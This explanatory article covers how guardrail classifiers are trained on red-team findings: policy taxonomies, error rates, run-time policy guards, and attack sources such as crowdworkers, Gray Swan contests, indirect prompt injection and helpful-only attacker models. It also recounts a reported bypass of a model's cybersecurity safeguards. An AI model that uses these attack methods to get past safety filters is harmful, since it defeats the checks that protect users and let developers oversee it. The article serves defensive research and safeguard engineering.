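# Guardrail classifiers trained on red-team findings: how they are built, deployed and compared

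## What a guardrail classifier is and where red teaming comes in

A guardrail classifier is a model that scores whether a user's message to an AI system, or the system's answer, breaks a written policy. It is separate from the model that chats or carries out tasks (the guarded model). The software around the two models uses the score to let a message through, block it or send it elsewhere.

The policy is the set of written rules for which content and uses a particular product permits and forbids. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which describes a filter built for the gaming platform Roblox, gives the example of content about dating, which may suit a service for adults but not one for under-18s. A guardrail classifier therefore estimates whether the people who wrote a particular policy would count a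 text as a violation, not whether the text is harmful in general.

Developers train many of these classifiers on records of red teaming, in which people or software deliberately try to make an AI system violate its policy. When someone finds a new way past the classifier, the developer retrains it.

The quality of such filters now affects when new models come out. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

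### Filtering and trained refusal

Developers also train the guarded model itself to refuse forbidden requests. This safety training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A classifier has its own weights and a much narrower task, and adding one does not change the guarded model's weights.

Jailbreaks are ways of prompting that exploit gaps in trained refusal to get a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this gap at Anthropic with an automated test on chemical weapons, using jailbreak attempts held out from the classifiers' training data. The system refused 14% of the attempts without classifiers and over 95% with classifiers on its inputs and outputs. The filter's developer designed the test, which covered a single domain, so the figures do not carry over to every kind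 of misuse.

The classifier also misses some harmful prompts, but the guarded model may still decline them. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The holes must not line up, because a filter that missed exactly the prompts that fool the guarded model would add nothing. OpenAI likewise trains its models to respond safely and puts classifiers around them. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this combination as "defense in depth".

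Separate filters are also easier to change. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for the biology classifier on its model Claude Fable 5, then retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, the update reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Most of the requests that were no longer diverted were everyday ones, such as questions about lab results or symptoms.

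The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues tested raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of production traffic. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, calls a guardrail "a tax on every request" because it adds delay and expense but no feature that a user asked for.

### One exchange through a filtered chatbot

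Suppose a student asks a chatbot why some household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The policy allows explaining household chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

The prompt goes first to an input classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1, say 0.08. The system acts only on items that score above a threshold, which the operator has set at 0.5, so this prompt moves on to the guarded model.

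An output classifier reads what the guarded model writes. The classifier designed by Sharma and colleagues gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), predicting whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the system can stop an answer mid-sentence. Other designs hold the text back until the check is complete, which makes the user wait a little longer.

If no score crosses the threshold, the student sees the answer and no sign of the two checks. If one does, the developer's design determines what happens next, since the classifier only produces a score. Most popular chatbots print a canned apology, according to Google's guidance for developers. Fable 5 instead passes the request to a less capable Claude model to answer.

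An input check saves compute by blocking a harmful request before the model answers it, while an output check catches harmful replies to innocent-looking requests. Some products use only one of the two. A third type, the exchange classifier, reads the response together with its prompt, because some responses look harmless without the question.

### Counting the mistakes

A classifier can miss a violating item or flag a harmless one, and developers describe these errors with several rates. In the invented example below, experts labelled 1,000 items, 100 as violating and 900 as harmless, and a classifier then scored them all.

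| Items | Flagged | Passed | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 90 | 10 | 100 | Recall: 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 | False-positive rate: 45 ÷ 900 = 5% |
| All | 135 | 865 | 1,000 | Precision: 90 ÷ 135 ≈ 67% |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real violations that the classifier flags, which is 90% in this example. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations, and it is the figure that matters to people who review the flags. In this example, one flag in three is a false alarm, even though the classifier flags only one harmless item in twenty.

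Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, is a poor guide when most items are harmless. It is 94.5% here, but a filter that never flagged anything would reach 90%. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in audits of human labellers at OpenAI. Harmless items were so common that overall agreement between labellers and auditors could be very high even if they often disagreed about violations.

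Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the operator raises it, and the classifier now flags 75 of the violating items and 9 of the harmless ones. The false-positive rate falls to 1% and precision rises to 89%, but recall drops to 75%. To improve recall without more false alarms, the developer needs a better classifier. Where a miss could be catastrophic, developers may accept many false alarms. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably harmless, a buffer that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a "safety margin".

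Precision also depends on how common violations are. They make up a tenth of the items in the table, a much larger share than in most real traffic.

### Why attacks make useful training data

In the traditional method, as OpenAI explains, a classifier is never given the policy itself. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier infers the rules from what the examples with each label have in common. If the examples leave out some kind of violation, the classifier has little to learn it from.

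Some kinds of harmful content are rare in ordinary traffic. When Markov and colleagues sampled prompts from OpenAI's users, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful content with threats. At those rates, a team that labelled prompts at random would have to read about 2.5 million to collect 1,000 examples of self-harm, and nearly 6 million to collect 1,000 hateful threats. A model can help by picking out likely or uncertain cases for people to label, and this method found up to 22 times as many violations as random sampling. But it requires a model that already works, and it can find only what users have already sent.

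Red teams deliberately try to make a system violate its policy. A red-team finding records the attempt, the system's response and a judgment of whether the response broke the policy. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers talk with Anthropic's models and try to make them behave badly. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 (none) to 4. The researchers released 38,961 attacks and suggested using them to build harmfulness classifiers, among other uses.

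Meta took up the suggestion. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) took opening prompts from Anthropic's collection, generated new replies with one of Meta's own models and had the company's red team label the results. Of the 13,997 prompts in the finished set, 48% were violations. That is far above OpenAI's few hundredths of a percent, though the comparison is rough because the two companies used different policies.

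Attackers also write differently from ordinary users. Ganguli and colleagues asked their crowdworkers to be creative and to avoid obvious profanity, which rules out the examples that a list of bad words would catch. Anthropic warns that people with a serious purpose disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A classifier trained only on blunt requests may learn to detect blunt wording instead of the violation itself. Markov and colleagues found that their model could learn to treat anything of the form "X is hateful" as hateful, whatever X was. They used software and human red teamers to find such errors, then added training examples to correct them.

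Red-team data has its own biases. About 50 of the crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the attacks in Anthropic's collection, so the data largely reflects the habits and imagination of a few dozen people. Meta's set covers topics unevenly, with only 89 prompts under suicide and self-harm and 3,915 under criminal planning. A classifier also can't learn what ordinary harmless use looks like from attacks alone, so developers mix in large amounts of harmless text.

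### From toxicity filters to constitutions

Filters of this kind are older than today's chatbots. In 2017 a team at Google released Perspective API, which flags toxic comments online, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will shut it down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI's 2022 moderation model covered a wider range of content (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and was trained partly on the company's own traffic. Inan and colleagues found tools of that generation a poor fit for chatbots, since each enforced one fixed policy and none distinguished a user asking for something from an AI system providing it. Their Llama Guard, released by Meta in December 2023, was a language model that received the policy along with the conversation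 and had separate instructions for judging prompts and responses. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers followed in 2025. Their policy is a constitution, meaning natural-language lists of permitted and restricted content, from which a language model generates training examples. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, each of which works on most forbidden requests in a domain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that screens every exchange with a classifier that uses very little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming nobody found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight test questions in the detail an undefended model would give.

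### From policy to retraining

The work of building and maintaining such a filter runs roughly in this order, though teams often go back a step:

1. The developer writes the policy and divides it into categories, with examples of what falls on each side of the line.
2. Red teamers, human or automated, try to obtain violations from the system. Labellers judge each attempt and response against the policy.
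3. The developer trains the classifier on these findings, usually together with machine-written examples and a large stock of harmless text.
4. Using data that the classifier has not seen, the developer picks a threshold that gives a tolerable balance of misses and false alarms.
5. The classifier goes into service alongside the guarded model's own refusals and other safeguards, such as limits on who may use the system.
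6. Red teamers attack the whole arrangement. The attack success rate is the share of their attempts that still obtain violating content.
7. The developer adds the new failures to the training data, retrains the classifier and checks that it has not started to block too much harmless use.

Fable 5 went through the last two steps in public. Within days of its release in June 2026, the US government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says the method exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do, but the company still trained a new classifier. Anthropic states that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

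## Turning a written policy into categories a classifier can learn

A policy written for people leaves a lot to judgment. A rule against helping with violent crime does not specify how to label a crime novel or a history of political assassinations. So before anyone labels training data, the developer divides the policy into categories and writes down what each one includes and excludes.

### From a hazard list to labels

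Many developers start from a public list by MLCommons, an independent organization that runs AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes its safety benchmark, sets out 12 hazards in three groups:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as chemical or nuclear ones.
- Nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property.
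- Contextual hazards: sexual content and specialized advice, which testers can leave out where they pose no problem for a product's users.

Each definition covers both acceptable and unacceptable responses. A response about violent crime is acceptable if it describes or gives information about the crime, and unacceptable if it enables, encourages or endorses it. For example, a history of assassinations is acceptable. Other hazards have narrower tests. A response counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. Medical or financial advice only needs a disclaimer, and the annotators who label responses do not check whether the advice is correct. A classifier trained on these labels would tend to pass bad advice with a disclaimer and flag good advice without one.

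Annotators must also judge the response, using the prompt only as context, and treat truly ambiguous content as benign. A response may include common knowledge, but it violates the policy if it assembles available facts into a plan for a crime. A bank robber in a story may urge an accomplice on, but the AI system may not encourage a crime in its own voice.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses 14 fixed categories based on the MLCommons list, coded S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (abuse of a code interpreter, a tool that lets a chatbot run programs). The classifier outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation for Llama Guard. An application can use the codes to handle a message about self-harm differently from one about fraud.

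Developers also have to decide how finely to divide the list. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven classes so that each has enough training examples, although this loses some detail. It bases the classes on the public standard because verdicts from a home-made list are hard to compare across systems.

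Roblox's policy, by contrast, has 25 categories, some of which hardly exist outside a gaming platform, such as paid random items and directing users off the platform. In the 2,872-example test set that Nandwana and colleagues released, seven of these categories have five examples or fewer, including intellectual property, which has one. That is too few to tell whether a classifier handles those categories well.

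### Why a constitution also lists permitted content

A constitution has separate lists for restricted and permitted content. For their chemical-weapons classifiers, Sharma and colleagues wrote a restricted list about acquiring, producing and weaponizing the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The permitted list has dozens of entries in three groups: ordinary chemistry, such as how soap is made; everyday tasks, such as writing a film review; and harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money. The third group is permitted because these classifiers screen only for chemical weapons, so other safeguards have to handle other harms.

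A language model then writes training examples for both lists. If it wrote them only for the restricted list, chemical vocabulary would separate most of the harmful examples from ordinary harmless text. The classifier could then score well in training by flagging chemistry, but in use it would block harmless questions from students and cooks. Examples from the permitted list remove that shortcut because they include harmless chemistry. Some permitted entries reuse the restricted list's vocabulary in innocent settings, such as purifying natural gas or getting access to a college laboratory.

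Sharma and colleagues tested how much the second list contributes by training classifiers without the examples generated from it, while keeping a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the permitted-list examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. The researchers think this is because the examples mark out more clearly which queries are harmless, and they use such queries to set the threshold. A classifier that gives harmless chemistry low scores can have a stricter threshold without blocking more of it. Removing any one of the three groups also made the classifiers worse. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false alarms by adding the topics that an earlier version had blocked too often and then retraining.

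The list works less well for expert material. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a benchmark of school and university exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the mistakes came partly from a limited understanding of chemistry and not only from how the rules were written.

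### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Most permitted topics in chemistry have little to do with weapons, but defenders and attackers in cybersecurity often do the same things. Anthropic trains Claude Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of use.

| Category | General example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences) | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
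| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Installing security patches | Allow |

Prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. Defenders regularly use a few of them, such as methods of evading security software, but Anthropic blocks these too because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Benign uses carry little or no chance of abuse. The text of a request is usually enough to identify a prohibited or benign use, although the difference can be small. For example, taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging it is prohibited.

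For requests in the middle, the text may not show which label is correct. A penetration tester hired by a bank and a thief trying to rob it could type exactly the same request. The tester has the bank's permission, but the classifier cannot verify that, and the thief can claim to have permission too. More training data would not help much, because a classifier trained on the same request with both labels can only learn how often each label occurs. Anthropic therefore gives each of the two categories a default, and expects to relax the stricter one when it has better ways of checking who the user is.

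Searching for software vulnerabilities is high-risk if it could find flaws that other widely available models cannot, and low-risk if other models or tools can already find them. The correct label therefore depends partly on what competitors have released, and it can go out of date even if the policy and the request stay the same.

### The August 2026 biology rewrite

Fable 5 launched with a much blunter rule for biology. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries so that people could use the model for other work while the company refined the classifier.

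Anthropic began the update of 7 August 2026 by rewriting the classifier's written policy, called a constitution, to set out in detail which benign uses it allows. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then generated new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. The update cut diverted biology requests by about 85%, but that drop does not show whether the new classifier misses more violations than the old one.

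Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. As with penetration testing, a legitimate request may look identical to a dangerous one. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A better-written permitted list can let through questions about lab results, which rarely resemble weapons work, but it can't separate legitimate requests to grow a pathogen from dangerous ones. For researchers who need to make such requests, Anthropic plans trusted access, which depends on who is asking.

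### Guards that read the policy at run time

When a developer changes a constitution, the classifier stays the same until someone generates new data and retrains it. Some newer guards instead take the policy as input, along with the content they judge.

One approach is to train on many policies at once. Nandwana and colleagues trained Roblox's guard on more than 384,000 examples, some from public datasets and some machine-written. They kept each dataset's categories and definitions instead of merging them into one scheme, so the model would learn to apply whichever scheme it received. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a piece of content, writes its reasoning and then gives a verdict. An operator can edit a rule and apply the new version to the next message.

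The policy for such a guard resembles a small constitution. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions, definitions of terms, criteria for violating and safe content, and short borderline examples of both. Its sample spam policy allows "How do I upload a product photo?" and even the badly formatted "HeLLo CLICK here FAST". It classes an unsolicited plug for an online course as likely spam and gives phishing the highest severity. It also labels requests for spam separately from spam itself, so "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" counts as a request.

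Small differences in wording matter because the guard can rely only on the text. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tries to use a tool and fails, which breaks a rule against attempting the operation but not one against completing it. OpenAI's guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and recommends stating which rule takes precedence when two conflict. It suggests about 400 to 600 tokens for a policy. The model can give reasonable output with policies of around 10,000 tokens, but long policies may confuse it, and each additional policy in the prompt lowers accuracy slightly.

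### Tests of whether guards follow the policy

A guard can be given a new policy and still classify by the categories it learned in training. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) compares several guards with the general-purpose models they were built from. Llama Guard 3 accepts policy definitions in its prompt, so in principle it can apply new ones. On a financial services policy, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 55% of violations, while the general-purpose Llama model of the same size caught 83% with almost the same precision (79%, against 80% for the guard). Training on one set of categories seems to have made the guard worse at applying another.

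To address this, Liu and colleagues changed the policies during training. They deleted some categories and edited others to make previously harmless requests violations, so the guard could no longer rely on a memorized list. Compared with ordinary training, this raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's recall on the financial policy from 55% to 78% but lowered its precision from 99% to 90%. With a small Gemma model, the method beat ordinary training but only roughly matched the untrained model.

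A more direct test is to delete the rule that a conversation breaks and keep the rest of the policy, so that the correct verdict becomes "safe". *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) found that the small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of such cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, trained specifically to apply supplied policies, changed its verdict in only 36%. Shuffling the rules, which should not affect the verdict, also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points.

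Li and colleagues built Latent Policy Guard to correct this. It has to name the rule behind every "unsafe" verdict, and they designed its training data so that no two examples share the same list of rules. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) later audited the guard in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* by replacing the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct, while leaving the situation and the other rules unchanged. Only 7.1% of verdicts changed, even though the guard pointed to the right rule in the list 91–95% of the time. The guard could name a rule without applying it, so a correct citation in a log is weak evidence that the guard used the rule.

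Sadhu and colleagues also designed a test that a guard cannot pass just by recognizing content that sounds bad. Each set crosses two rules with two situations. For instance, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other to keep them for at least 90 days. A company that kept its records for 400 days breaks the first rule and obeys the second, while one that deleted them after 30 days does the opposite. Neither the rule nor the situation alone predicts the label, and random guessing gets all four combinations right 6.25% of the time. Latent Policy Guard got all four right in 1% of 200 sets, and a general-purpose model that had to answer immediately got all four right in none. When the same model could reason step by step, it got all four right in about 74% of a sample of 40 sets.

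This result favours gpt-oss-safeguard, which also reasons before it answers, but it still has trouble with long policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 1,000 conversations, using policies at three levels of difficulty, and asked them to identify exactly which rules each conversation broke. The table gives the share of cases in which the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model found the exact set of violated rules.

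| Policy | Whole policy at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Similar rules built on invented concepts | 0.2% | 8.0% |

The scoring is strict because a typical conversation broke about six rules out of 16 to 33, and a single error made the whole answer wrong. A guard that only has to decide whether to block something could do its job with a much lower score. Still, the collapse in the middle row shows that the model could not work out how a full policy fitted together, although it could judge most individual rules when the researchers laid out the relevant context for each. GPT-5.5, the strongest general model overall in the test, read the whole policy at once and found the exact set of broken rules in 35.3% of cases with exceptions and conditions. Checking rules separately helps a smaller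 guard a great deal, but it requires a separate judgment for every rule. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the company's own test with several policies in one prompt, which counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. The larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, reached 46.3%.

The same guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, can do very well when the policy is short and it is given the relevant facts. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept an action fixed, such as issuing a refund, and changed only the evidence that someone had authorized it. gpt-oss-safeguard judged all 160 cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, a filter with fixed content-safety categories, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, since actions like refunds don't fall under any of its categories. But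 on a second set of requests, taken from published access-control examples, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 lawful ones. In one case it refused an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted herself, because it failed to follow an indirect chain of permissions.

These tests supplied evidence of permission along with the request. A public chatbot often has only the user's claim to be authorized, so even a guard that reasons well about authorization can't distinguish a hired penetration tester from a thief who claims to be one.

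### Fixed categories or a supplied policy

A small classifier trained on fixed categories can check every message quickly and with little compute, and its verdicts mean the same thing from month to month. It can also be more accurate. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. When the policy changes, however, someone has to collect or generate new examples and train the classifier again.

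OpenAI recommends supplied policies for harms that are new or changing, for subtle subjects that small classifiers handle badly, and for developers who have too few examples to train on. Reviewers can also check the written reasoning, although it can contain invented rules. This approach is slower and uses more computing power. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total compute for safety reasoning. To limit this, it uses small classifiers to pick out content about subjects such as biology or self-harm, and the reasoning model reviews only that content.

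A run-time guard is also useful to a team that plans to train a fixed classifier. OpenAI's guide suggests running a draft policy through gpt-oss-safeguard to find overly broad definitions and unclear examples. The team can then correct the policy before paying for thousands of labels based on it.

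## Collecting and labelling policy violations through red teaming

Once a policy has categories, the developer needs examples of violations. These come from paid crowds, in-house experts, public competitions, language models that write attacks, and traffic from deployed products. Each source covers some kinds of attack better than others, and a classifier trained on its examples will be weaker against the kinds it covers poorly, so most teams combine several sources.

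### What one record contains

A useful record includes more than the text of the attack. Anthropic's 2022 collection has ten fields per attack, and *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) identifies four as the most relevant: the transcript, the attacker's own rating of success, the type of model attacked and a set of topic tags. Humans tagged only 742 of the 38,961 records, about 2%, so a developer who wants to sort the attacks by policy category has to label nearly all of them.

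The invented record below shows what a developer would want to keep.

| Field | Invented example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Three turns in which a user asks for a fake bank notice as a prop for a play, with the model's replies | Text for the classifier to read |
| Policy category | Fraud | Checking that the data covers the policy |
| Attack family | Fictional framing | Checking variety, and holding back whole techniques for testing |
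| Target | Chatbot version 3.1, no filter | Repeating the attempt |
| Outcome | Prompt violates; last response violates, with 5 of 8 key details | Training labels |
| Source | Red-teamer 417, spring competition, second week | Keeping one person's attacks together when dividing the data |

The attack family is hard to label because attackers combine techniques. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. They used a language model to describe up to eight strategies in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, and the researchers settled on 27 strategies. The average attempt used about four of them.

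### Paid crowds

Anthropic's collection is old, and the models in it are far weaker than today's, but it is still a well-documented case of what a paid crowd produces. Most of the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers wrote one template, asking for an insulting term for some group beginning with some letter, and then swapped in different groups and letters. This produces dozens of very similar records in a few minutes.

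The crowd workers also missed some kinds of attack. None of them asked for a malicious program, although the models had been trained on Python code. The researchers found role-play attacks, in which the model plays a malevolent character, in their own informal testing, but these are missing from the released data. Some workers asked for instructions on making bombs or drugs, but the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers.

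The choice of target skews the data too. Nearly half of the attacks (17,739) targeted a single model with 52 billion parameters, whose only safeguard was a prompt of example conversations. Anthropic wanted many comparisons from that model to train another one. Success against it may be weak evidence that an attack would work on a model with safety training.

These quirks have spread to filters from three other companies, which all used the data that Anthropic published from its crowd workers. Meta started Llama Guard's training set from this data, and IBM did the same for its filter Granite Guardian (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025, *Granite Guardian*). Nvidia drew on it for the training set Aegis 2.0 (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025, *AEGIS2.0*).

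### In-house experts

Employees know what the product does and what would hurt the business. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, invited its staff to attack its xGen model in a hackathon lasting several weeks. According to Salesforce's *Red Teaming xGen Text Generation Model for Safety*, the organizers gave them a list of risks for inspiration, including whether the model would reveal sensitive customer data, which a crowdworker who didn't know the product would be unlikely to test. IBM also attacked its older Granite models internally and used the exercises to generate synthetic training data, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*.

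Giving red teamers a list of risks steers them towards what the company already fears. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions loose for this reason, and reviewers who later sorted a sample of the attacks into 20 topics often chose "Other". But the loose instructions may also explain why nobody thought to ask for code. The researchers suggested combining a list of risks with loose instructions, but said they did not know the right balance.

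In-house teams are also small, and colleagues tend to learn the same attack techniques from each other. Their advantage is greatest in labelling, where knowing the policy matters more than being inventive.

### Public competitions and the path from Arena to Cygnal

Gray Swan runs Arena, a website where anyone can attack AI systems for prizes. In spring 2025 it held a contest on AI agents, which use tools as well as answer questions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants, with more than 62,000 policy violations across 22 models. Part of the $171,800 prize pool depended on the total number of successes, and part on speed. This creates a milder form of the crowdworkers' problem, because once a participant has a template that works, the quickest way to score again is to swap in a new forbidden request. Some templates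 worked on many scenarios and models with minimal changes.

The later contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed focused on indirect prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a code file. Older training data barely covers such attacks. *AgentRedBench* (2026) notes that Llama Guard and three other well-known guards were trained on chat-style text rather than tool output.

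That contest's 464 participants made 271,588 attempts. They could see how the agent reacted before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. Participants saw the whole conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to provoke, so their attacks were better informed than most real ones would be.

Red teaming yields more successful attacks against models with weaker defences. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts (roughly 1,700 successes), while those on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 (roughly 60). The rarer successes are more valuable because they transfer better to other models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, these succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an easier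 target, worked on Opus 4.5. A classifier trained on the raw collection would therefore be trained mostly on attacks that the better models already resist. For their benchmark, the researchers took at most nine successes for each pairing of model and scenario, which limits the imbalance, though attacks on weaker models still dominate.

Gray Swan also sells Cygnal, a filter that screens prompts, responses and an agent's tool calls. When contest participants find a technique, Gray Swan records how to reproduce it and its severity class, according to the company's *Test Safety at Scale*. The company then updates Cygnal's detection models and adds the technique to Shade, its automated attack tool, according to *Stay Ahead of AI Threats*. Gray Swan's *Runtime Defense That Evolves as Fast as the Threats* promotes Cygnal as up to date, contrasting attacks "that stopped working months ago" with Cygnal's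 supply from over 23,000 red-teamers.

The argument is plausible, since public attack collections do age. But it comes from a vendor, Gray Swan, whose statements leave out how it labels the findings and what harmless text it adds. Rivals also can't easily copy the method, because access to the attacks is limited. After the prompt injection contest, each AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, the British and American government institutes received all the attacks, and the public received 95 attacks on a single model.

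### Attacks written by a language model

Writing attacks by hand is slow and expensive, so developers also use language models to write them. In an early example from 2022, researchers used one model to generate test questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies, as *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) recounts.

Sharma and colleagues built a more elaborate version for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker was a helpful-only model, meaning one trained to assist with any request and not to refuse harmful ones. It worked as follows:

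1. The researchers gave the attacker a forbidden question and descriptions of known jailbreak techniques.
2. The attacker outlined a conversation in stages, then filled in each stage. Planning first produced longer and more complex attacks.
3. The finished attack went to the target system, and other models judged whether the reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful.
4. Successful attacks went into a pool, from which the attacker drew examples for its next attempts.

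The first results made poor training data because many of the "successful" attacks had produced replies that sounded harmful but did not answer the question. Classifiers trained on everything that passed the judges flagged too many harmless prompts and scored lower on the automated tests. The team then had the helpful-only model answer the same question in plain form, and kept an attack only if the target's reply contained enough of the same information.

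After filtering, these attacks and the harmless conversations added to balance them generally made up less than 2% of the training samples. The team dropped them for the chemical-weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless conversations were too close to the restricted categories, which made the labels ambiguous. The team instead drew nearly all of the harmful examples from the constitution, then applied rewording, translation and jailbreak techniques.

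Padhi and colleagues at IBM relied more on automated methods. They collected 24 strategies for rewriting a plainly harmful prompt as a subtler one, and had a language model apply them one at a time or in random sets of three. For jailbreaks, they started with examples from earlier research and ran automated attacks against Mixtral and Granite models, which showed whether the prompts worked.

An attacker model can produce any number of examples in any category. But it mostly varies techniques that someone has described to it, and its pool of past successes biases it towards whatever worked before. The judge matters just as much, because if it mistakes a certain kind of empty reply for a violation, the attacker will produce more attacks that draw such replies.

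### Failures mined from live traffic

Logs of real use show how people actually phrase things, including mundane violations that red-teamers would not bother with. OpenAI found that violations are rare in such logs, so somebody has to choose which few messages to review. Reviewing only the messages that the filter flags would leave out the violations it misses.

A common remedy is to label the examples the classifier is least certain about. At IBM, Padhi and colleagues started with about 11,000 unlabelled pairs of prompts and responses, of which an early version of Granite Guardian judged only 409 responses harmful. They sent human annotators the 400 least certain of these and the 600 least certain of the rest, measuring uncertainty by how close the model's prediction was to even odds. This method misses violations that the model confidently judges harmless, which are the ones an attacker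 looks for.

Privacy also limits this source. Salesforce's *SFR-Guard*, which describes the company's family of guardrail classifiers, says that the training data includes usage by Salesforce employees with identifying details removed. Employees writing emails to customers seldom attack the system, so this material mainly teaches the classifier what business language looks like. To get violations in business language, Salesforce alters safe inputs to make them unsafe. It adds public data, including red-team attempts, and uses machine translation to cover other languages.

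### Starting with no attack data

A new team may have neither logs nor red-teamers. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, from the conference organizer SecWest, summarizes a 2026 talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju about building a prompt classifier without either. His team described attacks by the attacker's goal and the framing that disguises it. A language model wrote harmful prompts across the combinations of goal and framing, and an automated judge checked the labels. The classifier learned to predict the goal and the framing as well as whether the prompt was harmful.

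For example, a grid of ten goals and eight framings has 80 cells, and the team can fill them equally, which a crowd would not do. Labelling goals and framings separately also lets the team check that each framing appears with many goals and each goal with many framings.

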